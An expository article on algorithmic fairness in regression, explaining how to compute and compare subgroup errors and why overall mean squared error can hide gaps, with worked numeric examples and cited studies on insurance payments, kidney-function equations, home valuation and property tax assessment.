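# Subgroup error gaps in regression models and why they can disagree with overall mean squared error

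## Regression error, overall and by group

A regression model is a statistical model that predicts a number. Insurers use such models to set premiums, appraisers to value houses, and colleges to estimate applicants' first-year grades. The model's inputs, such as a house's floor area and age, are called features. A developer fits the model to past cases in which the true number is known, then evaluates it on a test set, which contains other cases with known true values that were not used in the fitting.

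A regression model's predictions are almost never exactly right, so the usual measure of error is how far off they are on average across everyone in the test set. That average can be small even when the model does much worse for a particular group, such as women, Black patients, or people on low incomes. Researchers in algorithmic fairness, which studies whether automated decisions treat groups of people justly, therefore also compute the error for each group and compare the results.

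### Three averages of the same errors

Suppose a model predicts annual salaries, and the test set holds six people. The figures below are invented and are in thousands of dollars.

| Person | True salary | Predicted salary | Residual | Squared residual | Absolute residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52 | 48 | +4 | 16 | 4 |
| 2 | 61 | 63 | −2 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 45 | 46 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 70 | 71 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
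| 5 | 58 | 53 | +5 | 25 | 5 |
| 6 | 49 | 44 | +5 | 25 | 5 |
| Sum | | | +10 | 72 | 18 |

The residual is the true value minus the predicted value, so a positive residual is an underestimate. Some authors subtract the other way round, so readers comparing papers need to check the sign convention. The mean of the six residuals is 10 divided by 6, or about +1.7, which means the model's predictions are about $1,700 too low on average.

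The mean residual shows whether a model overestimates or underestimates on average, but it is a poor guide to accuracy because errors in opposite directions cancel. The residuals of persons 1 to 4 add up to zero, although the model got all four salaries wrong. A measure of accuracy must therefore ignore the signs of the residuals.

The mean squared error (MSE) is the average of the squared residuals. Squaring keeps positive and negative errors from canceling out. Here the MSE is 72 divided by 6, or 12. Its unit is squared thousands of dollars, so people often take the square root to get back to thousands of dollars. This root mean squared error is about 3.46 here, or $3,460. The other common choice is the mean absolute error, which averages the residuals after dropping their minus signs. Here it is 18 divided by 6, or $3,000.

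Squaring gives large misses extra weight. A miss of 4 counts four times as much as a miss of 1 in the mean absolute error and sixteen times as much in the MSE, which is one reason the two measures can disagree about where a model does worse. The MSE is the usual default partly because ordinary least squares, the standard method for fitting linear models, picks the coefficients that minimize the sum of squared residuals. Many reports instead give R², which is 1 minus the ratio of the MSE to the variance of the true values. On a fixed set of people that variance is constant, so R² ranks models in the same order as the MSE.

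### The same people in two groups

Persons 1 to 4 are in group A, and persons 5 and 6 are in group B. The groups could be men and women, two ethnic groups, or salaried and hourly staff. The model doesn't need group membership as a feature, but the person measuring the error needs to know which group each person is in.

A group error is the MSE over the members of one group. *FairMT* (Hu, Lian and colleagues, 2025) uses this definition and also allows the mean absolute error in place of the MSE. The squared residuals for the four people in group A add up to 22, so the group error is 5.5. For the two people in group B they add up to 50, so the group error is 25.

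| | Everyone | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Mean residual | +1.7 | 0 | +5 |
| MSE | 12 | 5.5 | 25 |
| Root mean squared error | 3.46 | 2.35 | 5 |
| Mean absolute error | 3 | 2 | 5 |

The error gap is the difference between two groups' errors, here 25 minus 5.5, or 19.5. In dollars, a typical miss is about $2,350 in group A and $5,000 in group B. The overall figure of $3,460 overstates the typical miss for group A and understates it for group B.

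The overall MSE of 12 lies between the two group errors, and nearer to group A's. This is no accident. The total of the squared residuals over everyone is group A's total plus group B's total (72 = 22 + 50), and dividing by six people instead of by four or two just scales each group's average by its share of the people:

overall MSE = (A's share × A's MSE) + (B's share × B's MSE)

12 = (4/6 × 5.5) + (2/6 × 25)

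The same holds for any number of groups, as long as each person belongs to exactly one. Charpentier, Denis and colleagues (2026), in *Fair regression under localized demographic parity constraints*, state the general form, which weights each group's expected squared error by the probability that a person belongs to that group. It also holds for the mean absolute error and the mean residual, since both are plain averages over people. It doesn't hold for the root mean squared error, because the averaging has to come before the square root. Weighting the group values of 2.35 and 5 by group size gives 3.23, but the overall value is 3.46.

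Overall MSE weights each group's MSE by the group's share of the test set, which makes it uninformative about small groups. Suppose a group makes up 10% of the test set, and the MSE is 10 both in that group and among everyone else. If the small group's MSE doubles to 20, the overall MSE rises only to 11. If the majority's MSE also drops from 10 to 8.8, the overall MSE falls slightly, from 10 to 9.92, even though the gap between the groups has grown from 0 to 11.2.

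How bad could things be in a small group without the average giving it away? Squared errors are never negative, so a group's error can be at most the overall MSE divided by the group's share. For a 10% group that ceiling is ten times the overall figure, and for a 1% group a hundred times. Someone who knows only that the overall MSE is 10 cannot rule out an error of 100 in the 10% group. (That would require perfect predictions for everybody else, which won't happen, but an error of 40 or 50 needs nothing so strange.)

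Modenesi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?*, found a clear case in health data. They used synthetic records that other researchers had generated from the files of real patients. A commercial algorithm had scored those patients to help choose who would enter extra-care programs. The algorithm predicted medical costs, and Modenesi and colleagues converted its score into a prediction of each patient's number of active chronic conditions. Across the sample they audited, the converted score predicted 1.35 conditions on average and the records showed 1.36, with no detectable overall error. But the mean residual was 0.65 conditions higher for Black patients, who made up 11% of the records, than for White patients (confidence interval 0.47 to 0.82).

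Weighting each group by its size reconciles these figures. If everyone else in the records is White, the mean residual is about +0.58 for Black patients and −0.07 for White patients. So the score was, on average, more than half a condition too low for the one patient in nine who is Black, and a slight overestimate for the other eight cancelled this out. The records are synthetic, so the numbers describe the released data and not the original patients, but the same cancelling would happen in any data with these group shares and residuals.

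### Too low for a group, or only less precise

The error gap is worth measuring because a large error for a group generally means that the model works badly for that group. It can do so in two ways, which hurt people differently.

In the salary example, the model's predictions are $5,000 too low for both members of group B. Suppose it had instead predicted 54 for person 6, which is $5,000 too high. The squared and absolute residuals would not change, so group B's MSE would still be 25, the gap 19.5 and the overall MSE 12. Only the group's mean residual would change, from +5 to 0. The model would no longer systematically underestimate group B's salaries, but it would still predict them less precisely than group A's.

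A group's MSE equals the square of its mean residual plus the variance of its residuals, which measures how widely they scatter around their mean. Group B's MSE of 25 is 5² + 0 in the original version and 0² + 25 in the altered one. Real groups usually have both a nonzero mean residual and some variance. Adding 5 to every prediction for group B would eliminate its error in the original version, but adding any nonzero constant in the altered version would increase its MSE. Reducing the variance generally requires better information about the people in the group.

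The harm of a systematic underestimate is easiest to see when payments depend on the prediction. Many regulated health insurance markets in the United States use a regression formula to adjust what insurers receive, so that plans with sicker members get more. In *Fair Regression for Health Care Spending*, Zink and Rose (2019) give an example in which people with mental health and substance use disorders cost $10,000 a year on average, but the formula predicts $8,000. The mean residual for this group is +$2,000, so the insurer is underpaid by an average of $2,000 for each of these members. It then has a reason to make its plans unattractive to them through its choice of drugs, services and doctors, and Zink and Rose cite evidence that insurers do this. Evaluators typically judge these formulas by overall fit, measured by R², which does not show which members the formula underpays for.

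Imprecision alone would matter much less to that insurer, because overestimates and underestimates of equal size largely cancel over thousands of members. They do not cancel for a person who gets one decision based on one prediction, such as a credit applicant. Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, linked the credit reports of 50 million American consumers to property and marketing records and examined how well a widely used credit score predicted later default. R² was 16 to 18% lower for minority and low-income mortgage applicants. Blattner and Nelson note that problems of this kind can make scores noisier without raising or lowering them on average. Noisier scores make it harder for a lender to tell good borrowers from bad ones.

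They then modeled how lenders decide and used the model to estimate what would happen if scores were equally precise for every group. In the model, disparities in approval rates shrank by up to half, and nearly half of the additional approvals for minority applicants went to borrowers whom it would have been efficient to lend to all along. Default is a yes/no outcome, so this is only an analogy for regression, but the mechanism requires only that predictions be noisier for some applicants than for others.

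The altered salary example shows that a gap in MSE cannot distinguish these situations, so for most uses the mean residual should be reported too. In *Error Parity Fairness*, Gursoy and Kakadiaris (2022) go somewhat further. They think measures that ignore the direction of an error will rarely suit real applications, because predicting too low and predicting too high usually have different consequences. For example, when a salary prediction feeds into a job offer, only a prediction that is too low costs the applicant money.

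### Where the subject came from

Checking regression errors by group is older than machine learning fairness. Hutchinson and Mitchell (2018), in *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness*, trace it to T. Anne Cleary, who worked for the Educational Testing Service in the 1960s. After the Civil Rights Act of 1964, people were asking whether admission and employment tests discriminated against Black candidates. Cleary proposed that a test is biased against or in favour of a subgroup if a common regression line, fitted to predict something like college grades from test scores, gives predictions that are consistently too high or too low for its members, which today would be called a nonzero mean residual. Such research flourished for about a decade, then largely stopped after 1976 without agreement on which definition to use.

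When computer scientists took up fairness in the 2010s, they mostly worked on classifiers, which sort cases into categories such as "grant the loan" and "refuse it". Most of the familiar fairness measures are based on counts of false positives and false negatives in each group, the two ways a yes/no prediction can be wrong. Continuous predictions have neither unless one picks a cutoff, and a cutoff can treat equal errors differently. In the salary example, the model's prediction is $5,000 too low for both Person 5 (true salary $58,000, predicted $53,000) and Person 6 (true salary $49,000, predicted $44,000). With a cutoff of $55,000, Person 5 becomes a false negative, while Person 6 counts as correct.

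Fairness research on regression started slowly. Calders, Karim and colleagues (2013) described their paper as the first to fit linear regression models under constraints that limit the effect of an attribute such as gender on either the average prediction or the residuals. Agarwal, Dudík and Wu (2019), in *Fair Regression*, still found the earlier work limited in scope compared with work on classifiers, even though decision makers often rely on tools that estimate a continuous quantity, such as a first-year grade average. Gursoy and Kakadiaris (2022) noted that most of the regression papers dealt with training fairer models, and few with testing or measuring models already in use. In December 2025, Hu and colleagues wrote that group fairness in regression still had no universally adopted metric, and they listed four criteria then in use. Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity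 for Algorithmic Fairness*, call the literature on non-binary predictions "small but growing".

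## Choosing how to measure the error

Regression has no agreed fairness metric, partly because error itself can reasonably be measured in several ways. An analyst can report the mean residual, the MSE, the mean absolute error, the percentage error, R², or the correlation between predictions and true values. The choice of measure can change which group the model appears to serve worse.

### What the MSE combines

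The split of a group's MSE into systematic error and scatter follows from a little algebra. Call the group's mean residual m, and write each person's residual as m + d, where d is the distance between that person's residual and the group's mean. The squared residual is then

(m + d)² = m² + 2md + d²

Now average over the group. The term m² is the same for everyone, so it stays as it is. The distances d average to zero, because m is the mean, so the middle term drops out. The average of d² is the variance of the residuals. This leaves

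group MSE = (mean residual)² + variance of the residuals

(The variance here divides by the number of people. Many programs divide by one less than that, so the two sides won't match exactly in a small group.)

Suppose a model predicts salaries in thousands of dollars for two groups.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean residual | 0 | +4 |
| Standard deviation of the residuals | 5 | 3 |
| MSE | 0² + 5² = 25 | 4² + 3² = 25 |

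The error gap is zero, yet the model underestimates group B's salaries by $4,000 on average, and its residuals vary less in group B than in group A. With salaries in thousands of dollars, adding 4 to each of group B's predictions would cut that group's MSE from 25 to 9, well below group A's. The mean and standard deviation of each group's residuals show both differences, and readers can calculate the MSE from them.

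The mean residual can also mislead. Errors in opposite directions cancel, and ordinary least squares with an intercept and group membership among the features always gives each group a mean residual of exactly zero on the training data. A test set is therefore needed to show whether the model systematically misjudges a group.

Researchers in Norway found a systematic error of this kind in models for back surgery. Joakimsen, Lund and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction of Oswestry Disability Index and Numeric Rating Scale scores*, predicted how disabled patients would be a year after an operation, on an index from 0 (no disability) to 100. They built one model for herniated discs and another for spinal stenosis, a narrowing of the spinal canal. The mean absolute errors were 11.3 and 12.1 points. The mean residuals differed by native language:

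| Mean residual, in index points | Non-native speakers of Norwegian | Native speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Herniated disc | −1.9 | +1.3 |
| Spinal stenosis | −4.3 | +0.3 |

A negative residual here means patients ended up less disabled than the model predicted. Both models therefore underestimated how much surgery helped non-native speakers, and a surgeon who relied on them might recommend it to too few of these patients.

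An unsigned measure would barely show the 4.6-point difference in mean residuals between the language groups. If the errors are roughly normal, a mean absolute error of 12 corresponds to a standard deviation of about 15. With that standard deviation in both groups, the root mean squared error for stenosis would be 15.0 for native speakers and 15.6 for non-native speakers.

Joakimsen and colleagues concluded that the models were fair because the differences between subgroups were smaller than the index's standard error of measurement, about 6 points. That test seems too lenient. The standard error of measurement describes the imprecision in one patient's questionnaire score, which averages out over many patients, whereas a systematic shift does not. The researchers also counted a stenosis operation as a success only if disability fell by at least 14 points, and a shift of 4.3 points is almost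 a third of that. For any single patient, though, a shift of 4 points is small compared with a typical error of 12.

### When the direction of the error matters

Signed and unsigned error measures can also move in opposite directions when one model replaces another, as happened with the equations laboratories use to estimate kidney function.

Doctors judge kidney function by the glomerular filtration rate (GFR), the volume of fluid the kidneys filter each minute, adjusted for body size. Measuring it directly is laborious, so laboratories usually estimate it from the blood level of creatinine, a waste product. In earlier studies, Black participants had higher creatinine on average than other participants with the same measured GFR, so the standard equation included a term for Black race. In *New Creatinine- and Cystatin C–Based Equations to Estimate GFR without Race*, Inker, Eneanya and colleagues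 (2021) compared this equation with a version that dropped the race term, as some hospitals were already doing, and with a new equation fitted without race.

They tested all three on 4,050 people with a measured GFR, 579 of whom were Black. They reported median residuals instead of means, and subtracted the estimate from the measured value, so a positive number again means an underestimate. The last two columns show the Black median minus the non-Black median, first using the signed values and then using their absolute values.

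| Equation (ml per minute per 1.73 m²) | Median residual, Black | Median residual, non-Black | Signed gap | Gap in size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old, with race term | −3.7 | −0.5 | −3.2 | 3.2 |
| Old, race term dropped | +7.1 | −0.5 | +7.6 | 6.6 |
| New, fitted without race | +3.6 | −3.9 | +7.6 | −0.3 |

(The rounded medians for the new equation give 7.5. The figure of 7.6 is the one that Inker and colleagues report.)

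The old equation overestimated kidney function in both groups, and more so in Black participants. The new one underestimates it in Black participants and overestimates it in everyone else. The signed gap between the groups changed direction and more than doubled, while the gap in the size of the median error fell from 3.2 to 0.3. An analyst could therefore report that the disparity had nearly disappeared or more than doubled, depending on which gap they used.

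The two groups' errors are similar in size partly by accident of the data. An equation without a race term gives the same estimate to any two people of the same age, sex and creatinine level, so raising or lowering its estimates shifts both groups' residuals together. Inker and colleagues checked this by varying the weight of Black participants in the fitting data from 0 to 100%, which changed the error within each group but not the difference between the groups. About a third of the participants in the actual data were Black, and the resulting equation happened to divide this difference almost evenly between them.

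The last column also doesn't show how large individual errors were, because large errors in opposite directions can leave the median near zero. Inker and colleagues therefore also calculated the share of estimates that fell within 30% of the measured value, which was between 85 and 90% in both groups for all three equations. However, *Test accuracy of glomerular filtration rate estimation with creatinine and cystatin C* (2026), a study of people in England with moderate kidney disease, found the new creatinine equation less accurate in Black than in white participants.

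The direction of the error matters a lot to a patient. A GFR estimate that is too low can lead to earlier treatment, but also to a false diagnosis or the loss of a drug that doctors avoid when kidney function is poor. An estimate that is too high can hide kidney disease. Inker and colleagues focused on the signed difference because it could lead doctors to treat Black and non-Black patients differently at the same measured GFR, and it is the right measure for that concern.

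It does not settle which equation to use, though. A task force of two American kidney organizations recommended the new equation for all US laboratories, and *Kidney Function Assessment in African American Patients* lists performance, consequences for care and patient-centeredness among its criteria. Adding a second blood marker, cystatin C, makes the choice easier. Inker and colleagues found smaller differences between the groups when they added it to the race-free equation. *Bias and Accuracy of Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimating Equations in the US*, a 2024 meta-analysis, found the same average bias of −1.8 in Black and non-Black participants for equations with both markers, although the interval for Black participants was wide (−6.1 to 2.6).

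### Squared or absolute errors

The MSE and the mean absolute error both ignore whether a prediction is too high or too low, but they can still rank two groups differently. Suppose a model's predictions are off by 4 for all four people in group A. In group B, they are off by 1 for three people and by 9 for the fourth. Group A has the larger mean absolute error (4 versus 3), but group B has the larger MSE (21 versus 16).

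| | Misses | Mean absolute error | MSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 4, 4, 4, 4 | 4 | 16 |
| Group B | 1, 1, 1, 9 | 3 | 21 |

Group A has the larger mean absolute error, but group B has the larger MSE. Which measure to use depends on whether one error of 9 does more harm than nine errors of 1. It probably does if the model sets a drug dose, where small errors are harmless and a large one can be dangerous. If the model sets a fee, the harm to the customer grows in proportion to the overcharge, so the mean absolute error fits better. The MSE also depends heavily on a few extreme cases, so in a small group one unusual person can account for most of it.

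The mean absolute error has a drawback when the true values are skewed, as medical costs are. Suppose four members of a group cost their insurer $1,000 each and a fifth costs $16,000. The features don't distinguish between them, so the model must predict the same amount for all five.

| Prediction for everyone | Mean residual | Mean absolute error | MSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the median) | +3 | 3 | 45 |
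| 4 (the mean) | 0 | 4.8 | 36 |

A prediction of 1 has the lower mean absolute error, but it would underpay the insurer by $3,000 per member. A prediction of 4 has the lower MSE and gets the total right. The mean absolute error is therefore a poor measure when predictions have to add up to a correct total, as in the insurance payment formulas that Zink and Rose studied.

### R² and correlation

Analysts often compare R² between groups because it has no units and seems to put every group on the same scale. For one group,

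R² = 1 − (group MSE ÷ variance of the true values within the group)

Predicting a group's average for every member gives an MSE equal to the variance of the group's true values. R² is the share of that error that the model removes, so it depends on how much the true values vary as well as on how well the model predicts them.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of the true values | 100 | 400 |
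| MSE | 40 | 100 |
| R² | 1 − 40/100 = 0.60 | 1 − 100/400 = 0.75 |

Group B has two and a half times the MSE of group A but a better R². The model explains a larger share of the variance in group B, but outcomes there vary so much more to begin with that more error remains. The remaining error is what affects people in group B, so R² is the wrong measure for comparing the size of groups' errors. It is useful for checking whether the features carry any information about a group.

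R² for a group must be calculated with that group's own variance. The overall R² can be much higher than the R² in any group, because the overall variance includes the differences between the groups' averages. For example, if two groups of equal size have average outcomes 40 apart, and each has a variance of 100 and an MSE of 80, R² is 0.20 in each group. The overall variance is 500, so the overall R² is 1 − 80/500, or 0.84. A model can therefore have a high overall R² even if it has learned little more than the difference between the groups.

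The correlation between predictions and true values leaves out even more, because it stays the same if you subtract $5,000 from every prediction for a group or halve every prediction. The squared correlation is the R² the group would have after the best straight-line correction of its predictions. If it is much higher than the group's actual R², such a correction would remove a good part of the error. Correlation alone is adequate when only the order of people within one group matters. When people from several groups are ranked together, systematically underestimating one group lowers its members in the ranking without changing the correlation within any group.

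Fields, Rosenblatt and colleagues (2026) encountered this conflict in real data in *Racialized Heteroscedasticity in Neuroimaging Features, Behavior Measures, and Neuroimaging-Based Predictive Models*. They used brain scans of 3,892 White and 844 Black American children aged 9 and 10 to predict 36 measures of behavior and cognition, such as attention problems and impulsivity. The models had some predictive power for 20 of these measures. The correlation was higher for Black participants on 15 of the 20, which suggests that the models worked better for them. But the MSE was also higher for Black participants on 18 of the 20, so they had both a higher correlation and a higher MSE on at least 13 measures.

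Fields and colleagues attribute this to a difference in spread between the two groups. Of the 36 measures, 27 varied significantly more among Black participants and 3 varied significantly more among White participants. They think unequal social conditions, rather than anything inherent to race, probably account for the differences, but they did not test this.

They then ran a simulation in which a single feature had exactly the same relationship to the outcome in two groups, and only the variances differed. Their settings imply the following values, leaving sampling error aside:

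| | Variance of the feature | Variance of the outcome | Correlation | MSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 1 | 3 | 0.29 | 2.75 |
| Group 2, feature more varied | 2 | 3 | 0.41 | 2.50 |
| Group 2, outcome more varied | 1 | 6 | 0.20 | 5.75 |
| Group 2, both doubled | 2 | 6 | 0.29 | 5.50 |
| Group 2, outcome raised by half | 2 | 4.5 | 0.33 | 4.00 |

The bottom row shows the same pattern as the brain data, with a higher correlation and a higher MSE than in group 1. In the row above it, the correlations are identical but the MSE has doubled, so an analyst who checked only correlation would find no disparity.

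Users of fairness software still have to choose an error measure. Holistic AI's *Regression* documentation, for a fairness toolkit, lists the ratio of root mean squared errors, the ratio of mean absolute errors and the difference in correlations. It also describes a large positive difference in correlation as bias against the group with the higher correlation, which looks like a mistake, so users should check the sign.

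### Dollars or percentages

All the unsigned measures so far count a $15,000 error the same on a cheap house as on an expensive one. Percentage error divides each error by the true value, which can reverse the ranking of the groups.

Automated valuation models estimate what a house would sell for. Mortgage lenders use them, sometimes in place of a human appraiser. Brookings' *Governing Automated Valuation Models* (2023) notes that their performance is inconsistent in communities of color. Neal, Zhu and Young compared automated estimates with sale prices in Atlanta, Memphis and Washington, DC, in *Why Automated Home Valuation Technology Errors Disproportionately Affect Majority-Black Neighborhoods* (2021). The trade publication DS News reported that the errors were larger in dollars in majority-white neighborhoods, but larger as a percentage of the sale price in majority-Black neighborhoods,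 because houses there sell for less. A $15,000 underestimate is 13% of a $115,000 sale price but under 4% of a $415,000 one.

Neal, Perry and Zhu, in *To Err Is Automated*, give percentages for Atlanta sales in 2018. The error was 12.5% in majority-white neighborhoods and 31.1% in majority-Black ones. It reached 43.1% in the majority-Black neighborhoods that had also been subject to redlining, the marking of areas as poor lending risks on federal maps in the 1930s. To see how these percentages translate into dollars, apply them to two invented sale prices:

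| | Majority-white neighborhood | Majority-Black neighborhood |
|---|---|---|
| Sale price | $400,000 | $150,000 |
| Percentage error | 12.5% | 31.1% |
| Dollar error | $50,000 | $46,650 |

With these percentages, the dollar error is larger in the majority-white neighborhood if its houses cost more than about two and a half times as much as houses in the other neighborhood.

Unlike some other studies, one by the valuation company Veros found no link between the size of its model's errors and the racial makeup of an area, according to National Mortgage News' *Two reports present very different pictures of appraisal bias*. Veros was testing its own product, and its study also considered features of the local housing, such as age and number of rooms. Adjusting for such features helps explain why errors differ, but it is less useful for measuring which owners they affect, since an owner whose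 house is hard to value because of its age still gets an inaccurate valuation.

Percentage error is undefined when the true value is zero and can be huge when it is close to zero, as a healthy person's annual medical costs can be. It also favors low predictions, because an underestimate of a positive quantity can't be off by more than 100%, but an overestimate can. If a house is equally likely to sell for $100,000 or $300,000, a prediction of $200,000 is off by 100% or 33%, an average of 67%. A prediction of $100,000 is off by 0% or 67%, an average of only 33%, even though it is $200,000 too low half the time. Analysts can avoid this asymmetry by using the logarithm of the ratio of predicted to true value, which treats predictions of double and half the true value as equally large errors.

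Property tax is a clear case for measuring error in percentages. An American homeowner's bill is generally proportional to the home's value as set by a local assessor. *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent* (Smith, Harvey and colleagues, 2026) points out that, in a simple system without exemptions, the percentage error in that value equals the percentage by which the owner's real tax rate departs from the official one. With a 1% tax, an assessment of $120,000 on a $100,000 house produces a bill of $1,200, a real rate of 1.2%. The same $20,000 error on a $400,000 house also costs its owner an extra $200, but raises the real rate only to 1.05%. Measuring error in dollars ignores this difference, which matters if everyone should pay the same share of their home's value.

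### How assessors check for overvalued cheap homes

Tax assessors measure error with the assessment ratio, which is a home's assessed value divided by its sale price. If cheap homes tend to have higher ratios than expensive ones, owners of cheap homes pay a higher tax rate relative to sale price, and the assessments are called regressive.

The International Association of Assessing Officers (IAAO) is rewriting its guidance on these ratios. A draft of IAAO's *Standard on Ratio Studies* (2026) has a small example with five houses, here in order of price:

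| Sale price | Assessed value | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| $240,000 | $250,000 | 1.04 |
| $325,000 | $375,000 | 1.15 |
| $438,000 | $400,000 | 0.91 |
| $480,000 | $520,000 | 1.08 |
| $850,000 | $700,000 | 0.82 |

The coefficient of dispersion (COD) measures how widely the ratios scatter. It is the average distance of the ratios from their median, as a percentage of that median. Here the median is 1.04 and the COD is 9.6%. Santa Fe County's *IAAO Standards* gives a guideline that a COD of 15% or less tends to go with good uniformity.

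The price-related differential (PRD) measures whether assessment ratios differ systematically between cheap and expensive homes. It is the plain average of the ratios, in which every house counts equally, divided by the weighted mean ratio, which is total assessed value over total sale price. Expensive houses count for more in the weighted mean, so if their ratios are low, they pull it below the plain average and the PRD rises above 1. Here the PRD is 1.003 / 0.962, or 1.04. Values above 1.03 suggest regressive assessments, and values below 0.98 suggest the reverse.

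These five houses pass the test for scatter but fail the test for tilt. Five sales are too few to judge a county, but the same thing happens on a larger scale. The Idaho State Tax Commission (2026) reported that 9.8% of the property categories it tested in 2025 failed the COD standard and 43.2% failed the PRD standard. An assessor who checked only scatter would have missed most of the failures.

The PRD is easy to calculate, but the Nebraska Tax Equalization and Review Commission notes that it is biased upward by construction and can mislead when samples are small or contain extreme values. Readers should also check which mean the analyst used as the denominator. A table in the IAAO draft describes the PRD as the weighted mean divided by the mean, which would turn 1.04 into 0.96 and make these regressive assessments look progressive. An alternative, the price-related bias, estimates the percentage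 change in the ratio each time a home's value doubles. The draft mainly emphasizes a new test, the Vertical Equity Indicator, which IAAO (2025) described as not yet part of its official guidance.

Researchers often fit a line to the logarithm of the ratio against the logarithm of the sale price. A negative slope means that cheap homes have higher ratios. Smith and colleagues found a negative slope in 98% of US counties between 2018 and 2023.

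Any imperfect model would produce some of that tilt. Suppose that, among houses with the same predicted price, the prediction is right on average. A straight line fitted to predicted prices against true ones then has a slope equal to R². With an R² of 0.75, a house that sold for $100,000 less than the average has a predicted price only about $75,000 below it, so the model overvalues it by about $25,000. The prediction stays too close to the average because the features don't capture everything that made the house cheap. The same thing happens when someone checks a model of earnings separately on high and low earners. This doesn't excuse regressive assessments, since the owners still pay the tax, but a tilt across true values isn't evidence of deliberate favoritism, and better features should reduce it.

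Scatter and tilt do not always improve together. *Fairness Drift* (Liu, 2026) examines Cook County, Illinois, which replaced simple regressions and manual adjustments with a machine-learning model. In Chicago, the average percentage error fell from 40.0% to 28.0%. The slope was about −0.43 in 2020, so a home twice as expensive had an assessment ratio about 26% lower. The new model raised the slope by 0.216, which cut that difference to about 14%, though the statistical evidence for this is weaker in one of Liu's two specifications (p = 0.08). In the northern suburbs, the average error fell slightly, from 17.1% to 15.9%, but the slope hardly changed.

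Tax appeals can make assessments more accurate on average but also more regressive. Smith and colleagues report that, in Cook County between 2021 and 2023, owners of the most expensive fifth of homes appealed four times as often as owners of the cheapest fifth. A successful appeal corrects an overvaluation, which lowers the average error, but if most of the corrections go to expensive homes, the assessments become more regressive. However, Liu found that appeals did not undo Chicago's improvement.

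The date of the comparison also matters, because assessments stay fixed for years while prices change. In Cook County's southern suburbs, the slope went from −0.46 to −0.38 before the county had changed any assessed values. Prices in the cheaper neighborhoods had risen faster, which lowered their ratios of assessed value to price.

### Matching the measure to the purpose

For each common purpose, the table lists a suitable measure and a second statistic that makes up for that measure's main weakness. Whether to compare groups by a difference or a ratio is a separate choice.

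| Purpose | Measure | Report alongside it |
|---|---|---|
| Check whether payments, scores or estimates run too high or too low for a group | Mean residual | Standard deviation of the residuals |
| Compare accuracy when large misses do disproportionate harm | MSE, or its square root | Mean residual |
| Compare accuracy when harm grows in proportion to the miss | Mean absolute error | Mean residual, especially with skewed outcomes |
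| Compare errors relative to what each person has or pays | Percentage error or log ratio | Error in the original units |
| Check whether cheap items are overvalued relative to expensive ones | Slope of log ratio on log price, or PRD | COD |
| Find out how informative the features are within a group | R², using the group's own variance | Group MSE |
| Rank people within one group | Correlation | Mean residual, if the ranking will mix groups |

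## Choosing a rule for comparing groups

After calculating an error measure for each group, an analyst needs a rule for comparing the values. Some rules reduce the values to one number, such as the difference between the largest and the smallest. Others set a standard that a model either meets or fails. The choice of rule can change which of two models looks better.

### Differences, ratios and the worst group

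The table gives group errors for four invented models, with three common summaries.

| Model | Group A | Group B | Group C | Largest − smallest | Largest ÷ smallest | Worst-group error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 8 | 3 | 12 |
| 2 | 1 | 5 | 9 | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| 3 | 20 | 22 | 24 | 4 | 1.2 | 24 |
| 4 | 4 | 12 | 12 | 8 | 3 | 12 |

Model 2's error is 3 points lower than model 1's in every group. The difference between groups is therefore the same for both models, but the ratio makes model 2 look three times as unequal. Neither summary shows how large the errors are. Model 3 has the smallest difference and ratio, but the largest error in every group.

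The worst-group error does show that, and it ranks model 2 first and model 3 last. However, it gives models 1 and 4 the same rank, even though group B's error is 50% higher in model 4. *Lexicographically Fair Learning* (2021) breaks such ties by comparing the second-largest group errors, which favors model 1.

Differences also depend on units. Changing salaries from thousands of dollars to dollars turns an MSE gap of 8 into 8 million but leaves the ratio unchanged. Ratios can mislead when errors are small. For example, group errors of 0.1 and 0.4 have a ratio of 4, even if both are too small to notice. When there are only a few groups, the simplest remedy is to report every group's error next to the summary.

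With many groups, it is hard to avoid summarizing the results. *Penalized Fair Regression for Multiple Groups in Chronic Kidney Disease* (2025) finds no consensus on how to combine them. It compares each group with a reference group and studies ways of combining those gaps, including a plain average and the maximum. If four groups have gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 9, the average is 3 and the maximum is 9. The average hides how badly the model serves the fourth group, and the maximum would still be 9 if all four groups had gaps of 9.

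### Cut-offs in software toolkits

Some toolkits come with a cut-off for the ratio. Holistic AI's *Measuring Bias in regression*, a tutorial for the company's software, uses a "fair range" of 0.8 to 1.2. In its example, a model predicts students' final mathematics grades, and the ratio of girls' to boys' root mean squared error is 1.13, which the tutorial treats as acceptable. The ratio of the MSEs is the square of that, 1.29, which is outside the range, so whether the model passes depends on which error measure the analyst uses.

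Whether a ratio passes also depends on the order of the groups. A ratio of 1.22 fails, but dividing the other way round gives 0.82, which passes. The tutorial doesn't apply its range consistently, either. The model is 0.35 times as likely to place a girl as a boy in the top fifth of predicted grades, and the tutorial also calls this acceptable.

The figure of 0.8 resembles the "four-fifths rule" in US employment regulation, under which the selection rate for any race, sex or ethnic group should be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. Fairlearn's *Common fairness metrics* explains that a rate below 80% is only preliminary evidence of discrimination, and that the rule has no validity outside that legal setting. The rule also compares how often employers select people, not how large prediction errors are, so it can't show whether a 25% larger error is harmful in house valuation or in medicine.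 A defensible cut-off has to be based on the consequences of an error in the application at hand.

### Three criteria on errors

Y is the true value, f(X) is the prediction from features X, and A is the group. E[… | A = a] is the average over group a.

The equal-error criterion requires, for any two groups a and b,

E[(Y − f(X))² | A = a] = E[(Y − f(X))² | A = b]

Chi, Tian and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding and Mitigating Accuracy Disparity in Regression*, call this accuracy parity. Exact equality is hard to reach in practice, so they use the size of the error gap to measure how far a model is from it. The criterion is simple and matches a common intuition that a system should work equally well for everyone. But a model can meet it by being equally bad for every group, as model 3 illustrates.

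Bounded group loss replaces the comparison with a limit, written ζ (zeta):

E[(Y − f(X))² | A = a] ≤ ζ for every group a

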